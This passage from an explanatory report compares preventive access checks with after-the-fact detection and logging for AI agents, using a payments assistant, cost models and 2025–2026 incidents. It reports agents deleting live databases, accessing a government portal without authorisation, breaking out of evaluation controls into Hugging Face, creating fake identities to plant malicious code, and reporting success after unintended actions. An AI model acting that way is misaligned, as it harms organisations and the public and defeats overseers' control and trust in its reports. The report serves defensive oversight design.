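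Access control meets the condition, because the violation is the attempt at a forbidden operation. So do access rules that depend on earlier steps, as Basin and colleagues (2012) point out. Schneider writes such rules as security automata, simple machines that keep track of what has happened so far and reject any step they have no entry for. This one requires a fresh confirmation from an officer for each payment run:

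| State | An officer confirms a run | An agent asks to start a run |
|---|---|---|
| No unused confirmation | Move to "one unused confirmation" | Refuse |
| One unused confirmation | Stay in this state | Allow, then move to "no unused confirmation" |

The automaton allows Monday's run, which the officer confirmed, and refuses Tuesday's, which followed from a question. It can do this only because the steps it monitors include confirmations.

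A check that can only refuse actions can't make anything happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a mechanism can bar a seller who has received payment from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. The payment service likewise can't enforce "the company eventually pays every approved invoice", because the company could always still pay later. If the rule sets a deadline, an unpaid invoice violates it once the deadline passes, but no mechanism can prevent that violation by stopping time.

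Information leaks are difficult for a different reason. Suppose the assistant pays suppliers in an order that depends on their confidential credit ratings. The payments look normal, and somebody can spot the leak only by comparing their order with the order under different ratings. The company could enforce a stricter rule that prevents certain leaks, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send messages once it has read a file. But that would also block many harmless messages.

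Schneider's result assumes that the mechanism can observe every relevant step, that it can stop the program, and that the program can't tamper with it. Basin and colleagues refine this by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, once the payment file has reached the bank, the payment service can observe what happens but can't prevent it.

### Allowing first and auditing later

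Povey (1999) argues in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely consider the risks of refusing access. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The employee doesn't have permission to fix it and cannot find the system administrator.

Povey calls an action like this fix questionable, meaning that it goes beyond the user's normal permissions but may well be legitimate. An optimistic system allows such actions, records them, and lets an administrator reverse them later, but it still refuses actions that the administrator has classed as dangerous. Before the system permits a type of action, somebody must certify a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. Each action must also write everything needed to reconstruct and reverse it to an append-only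 log, which programs can add to but not change.

Allowing actions first and checking them later suits much of what the accounts-payable assistant does. If it adds an unnecessary note to an invoice, a clerk can delete the note. But a payment run is hard to reverse, even though it is easy to log, because the company needs the bank and the suppliers to cooperate. Povey concluded that financial systems should keep strict checks because of the risk of fraud, while hospitals and other workplaces where time is critical may do better to allow actions first. He expected most organisations to use both approaches.

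His argument is weaker for agents because it depends on users generally behaving well and rarely taking questionable actions. Part of the remedy is to explain the mistake to the user or discipline them. A clerk will probably remember this, but an agent may make the same mistake in its next task unless somebody changes its instructions or its role. It may also repeat the mistake many times before anyone reads the log.

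Hospitals and other organisations also use "break-glass" access, which lets a person override a refusal in an emergency but triggers an alert and a later review. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes such techniques as a response to the tension between giving people too little access to do their jobs and giving them so much that breaches become more likely. The company could let the finance director start a payment run this way if the confirmation software fails on the day a tax payment is due. It shouldn't give the assistant the same power, because a model that mistakes a question for a payment request could also mistake an overdue invoice for an emergency.

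### Rare events and false alarms

Detection also has to pick out a few unwanted starts from thousands of ordinary ones. Let p be the share of starts that are undirected, d the share of those that a detector finds, and f the share of properly requested starts that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When the events a detector looks for are rare (p is tiny), even a low false alarm rate (f) can produce more false alarms than real ones. People tend to overlook this, and in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed how it affects computer security. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so p is 0.00002. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate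 of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000.

Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms long before that point. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories.

Undirected starts could be more common than his intrusions. Suppose a company's agents start 10,000 runs each month, 50 of them are undirected, and a detector finds 80% of those 50.

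| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |

Good prevention lowers the share of the detector's alarms that are real. If a preventive check has already stopped 45 of the 50, the detector finds four of the other five. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it still produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

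*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on how long to wait before acting. Waiting is less attractive for payments, because the money may leave the account in the meantime.

The company can avoid most false alarms by comparing each run with the confirmed records and flagging any run without a match. But it can make the same comparison before the run starts. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour are more useful where no such records exist.

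### A cost model

The following model uses invented figures to compare prevention with detection. As before, agents start 10,000 runs a month, and 50 are undirected. Each undirected start causes $2,000 of harm on average, so without any controls the company loses $100,000 a month. The remaining harm depends on three values:

- m, the share of undirected starts that prevention misses, here 0.1;
- d, the share that detection finds, here 0.8;
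- r, the share of the harm that the company recovers in the cases it finds, here 0.7.

Prevention leaves a share m of the harm, and detection leaves a share 1 − dr. If their misses are independent, using both leaves m(1 − dr).

| Controls | Share of harm remaining | Remaining harm per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100,000 |
| Prevention | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| Detection | 0.44 | $44,000 |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.044 | $4,400 |
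| Detection with d = r = 0.98 | 0.0396 | $3,960 |

At equal running cost, prevention is better when m < 1 − dr. With the original d and r, it could miss up to 44% of undirected starts and still be better. Detection beats a preventive check with m = 0.1 only if dr exceeds 0.9, which requires both d and r to be above 0.9. That is plausible for file edits when software records every change and can restore the old version. For payments, a company seems very unlikely to get 98% of the money back.

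A role check misses only undirected starts by authorised principals, so the company can lower m by withdrawing start permissions that agents don't need.

The assumption that misses are independent is also optimistic. If the preventive check and the detector both rely on a token that names the officer, a planted instruction that gets past one will probably get past the other. The harm would stay at $10,000 if the detector found none of the five starts that prevention missed, and would fall to $3,000 if it found all five.

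Prevention sometimes blocks work that somebody wanted, and detection sometimes sends staff to investigate nothing. Let b be the share of the 9,950 properly requested starts that prevention blocks by mistake, and c the cost of each. Let a be the cost of investigating a false alarm. The monthly totals are then:

- prevention: $100,000 × m + 9,950 × b × c;
- detection: $100,000 × (1 − dr) + 9,950 × f × a.

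If prevention wrongly blocks 1% of requested starts at $50 each, its total cost rises from $10,000 to $14,975. Leaving false alarms aside, it remains cheaper than detection until a wrong block costs about $342. If it wrongly blocks 5%, that threshold falls to about $68. A delayed payment run could easily cost more than that if a supplier stops deliveries. A fair comparison would also count the cost of detection's false alarms.

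The average of $2,000 could come from 50 similar mistakes, or from 49 harmless starts and one that costs $100,000. In the second case, the company can't rely on recovering 56% of the harm each month, because detection will miss the expensive start entirely one time in five. A company should therefore judge its most damaging workflows separately. It also has to estimate the number of undirected starts for itself.

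### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Two database deletions, which Qu and colleagues mention as motivation for their benchmark, show why a single recovery rate can mislead. In 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS during a migration, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

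A role rule could have blocked both deletions. Deployments and migrations may need to change a live database, but they seldom need permission to delete it. The rule would have worked only if the agent had no other credential with that permission. Detection was probably not the main difficulty, because a missing database soon causes errors in the software that depends on it. But PocketOS lost its backup along with the original, which removed the most obvious way to correct the damage. In the model, d can be close to 1 while r is close to 0.

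Detection took much longer in the case of the Australian Medicare portal, which holds statistics on the country's public health insurance. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no sign that it obtained patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

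OpenAI found the access on 11 August, 54 days after it occurred, while reviewing earlier evaluations, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese report based on coverage by BetaNews. Information Age says OpenAI began its review of model behaviour after the Hugging Face incident in July, so an unrelated case seems to have prompted the discovery. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government received no notification until 10 September, 84 days after the access. The government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, and an investigation will look at why.

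The agent had no authority to see the non-public files, and the portal had refused some of its requests, so the problem was enforcement. Mynavi News reports that the agent wrote to files in the portal. OpenAI might have prevented this with a rule that limited the agent to reading pages on approved public sites. But OpenAI's software couldn't necessarily distinguish the portal's public files from its non-public ones, so the portal had to enforce that restriction itself.

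Restrictions also failed in the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The OpenAI agents that broke into its systems had no permission to do so, and they were taking part in an evaluation with controls meant to keep them off the internet. Another written role rule would have changed little, because the necessary rule already existed.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack within five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the source. The article also cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages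 and files, so a monitoring system would have had plenty of material to examine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster in another case the article describes. During an evaluation, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour, though that time may be measured from the alert rather than from the agent's first action.

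AISI could have blocked the action by confining the agent to its test systems and enforcing that limit on every outgoing connection. The open-source project couldn't have applied such a rule, because its maintainer saw what looked like an ordinary contributor. A role check can work only where the software recognises the agent and controls what it does.

Sometimes a role rule would have allowed the unwanted action. Mint describes how Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard in September 2026 and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had chosen the "Always" setting for a permission but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. This is closer to an unwanted payment run than the intrusions are, because the agent had a standing permission that covered more than the user realised.

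These incidents can't show which approach works better overall. The public hears about unauthorised actions only after somebody finds them, so the detection times exclude cases that nobody has noticed. Refused actions rarely make the news, so successful prevention is underreported. Several of the incidents also took place during evaluations by AI developers or testers, where agents may face more unusual tasks and weaker safeguards than they would in an accounts department.

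### How much companies can see

Surveys of companies cover more ordinary use, although most of them come from firms that sell security products. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% of them said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* identifies the company behind the survey as Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems.

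The two percentages can both be true, because a company may have a good general view of its agents without recording each action. The lower one matters more for detection, since nobody can find an unwanted start that wasn't logged. TechRadar also reports that 24% of organisations had seen AI trigger an unauthorised action in the past year, though this doesn't show how often agents do so.

Only about a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, the lowest share for any option. Illumio has a commercial interest in that finding, but a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey points in the same direction. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents to that survey require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Token Security sponsored the survey, which sampled 418 people (Salivio,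 2026, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*).

In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% of organisations said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. About 4% first learned of the problem from a customer or partner. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a survey by Trellix, which also sells security software. The 600 heads of security surveyed estimated that it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Those incidents include some caused by AI, but employees caused most of them.

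Fifteen hours would be a slow response for a payment run. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company can recover everything at first and that the recoverable share, r, halves every five hours. After 15 hours, r is 0.125. If detection still finds 80% of undirected starts, the company is left with $90,000 of harm a month, almost as much as with no controls. Responding within one hour reduces this to about $30,400, still three times the figure for prevention.

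### What detection adds

Detection can use information that didn't exist when the payment service made its decision. A supplier may return a duplicate payment, or an officer may see a run in the accounts and say she never asked for it. An auditor can also compare many runs, which helps with policies that Schneider's mechanisms can't enforce exactly. If the assistant always pays one supplier early, no single run looks wrong, but a few months of records may reveal the pattern.

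Detection after the fact can also find routes that nobody thought to close, such as the colleague's rule about urgent notes. Comparing runs with confirmations in the evening would reveal a payment run that started this way, and an administrator could then remove the rule or add a check to it.

Collecting logs doesn't ensure that anyone will notice such a run. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who heads a security firm, says, "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this." The company can test its own detection by having an agent start a harmless workflow that nobody requested, such as the comparison of supplier statements, and timing how long staff take to notice.

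### What to record

When a workflow starts, the most important field to log is the origin of the start, because without it an unwanted run looks like any other. The table shows the evidence for Tuesday's payment run, adapted from the Infosecurity Magazine article's recommendations and Povey's requirement for a way to reverse the action. It assumes the payment service checked only the start rule and let the run through.

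| Field | Entry for Tuesday's run | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task and run | One identifier for the task, another for the run | Which actions belong together |
| Agent, its owner and the user | Accounts-payable assistant, finance director, payments officer | Who can explain the run or stop the agent |
| Origin | "why is invoice 4471 unpaid?" | Whether anybody asked for the run |
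| Permissions in force | The roles and task grants active at 14:00 | Whether the role was too wide |
| Decision | Allowed, with the version of the rule and the facts it used | Why the check let the run through |
| Material the agent read | Invoice 4471 and the payment schedule | Whether planted text could have prompted the run |
| Effect | 301 payments, with amounts and bank accounts | How much harm there is to correct |
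| Means of reversal | The bank's recall reference and deadline | What the company can still recover |

The payment service should write these entries itself, in a store that the agent can't alter. An agent's own account isn't a substitute. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber tells ITPro that an agent sometimes takes an action nobody intended and then reports that everything went fine.

The log also has to cover every route to an action. Qu and colleagues recorded their coding agents through two channels because a log of commands alone would have missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't go through the command line. A payments log would likewise need to include workflows started by schedules, events and other workflows, as well as by direct requests.

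Shared accounts make even a complete log less useful. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity company Aembit. The survey found that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under people's identities, and 68% can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

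More logging isn't always possible or desirable. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detection, cited by 46% of respondents. The officer's messages may contain personal information, so the company could store only the message that led to the run and restrict who can read it. An agent that can only summarise public documents needs much less detailed records than one that can move money.

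### Using refused starts to improve roles

The payment service's refusals are useful evidence about the roles. Each month, the assistant's owner can review the refusals alongside the origin of each request and sort them by the follow-up each one needs.

| What the log contains | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Refused starts that nobody asked for | Keep the refusal, and find out why the agent keeps trying |
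| Refused starts that an authorised officer clearly wanted | Add a proposal route or a narrow task grant |
| A start permission that the agent hasn't used for months | Withdraw it |
| Allowed starts that nobody asked for | Withdraw the permission or require confirmation |

The number of refusals alone shouldn't decide whether the company grants a permission. If it did, an agent that repeatedly misread questions would eventually gain the right to start payment runs. The owner needs to ask the officers which starts they wanted. Their answers also provide an estimate of b, the share of requested starts that the rule blocks by mistake.

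Estimating m is harder, because a missed start looks like an allowed one. If an auditor checks 200 randomly chosen allowed starts and finds that someone asked for each one, the true share of undirected starts could still, by a standard calculation, be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000. In the model, only five undirected starts a month get past prevention, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none of them. Comparing every payment run with its confirmation makes more sense, with manual checks kept for workflows that have no such record.

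Many companies give a new agent broad access while they learn what it needs. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Starting with a narrow role avoids depending on that later restriction. If the role blocks legitimate work, the people affected have a reason to ask for a change, whereas hardly anyone will complain that an agent has a permission it doesn't need.
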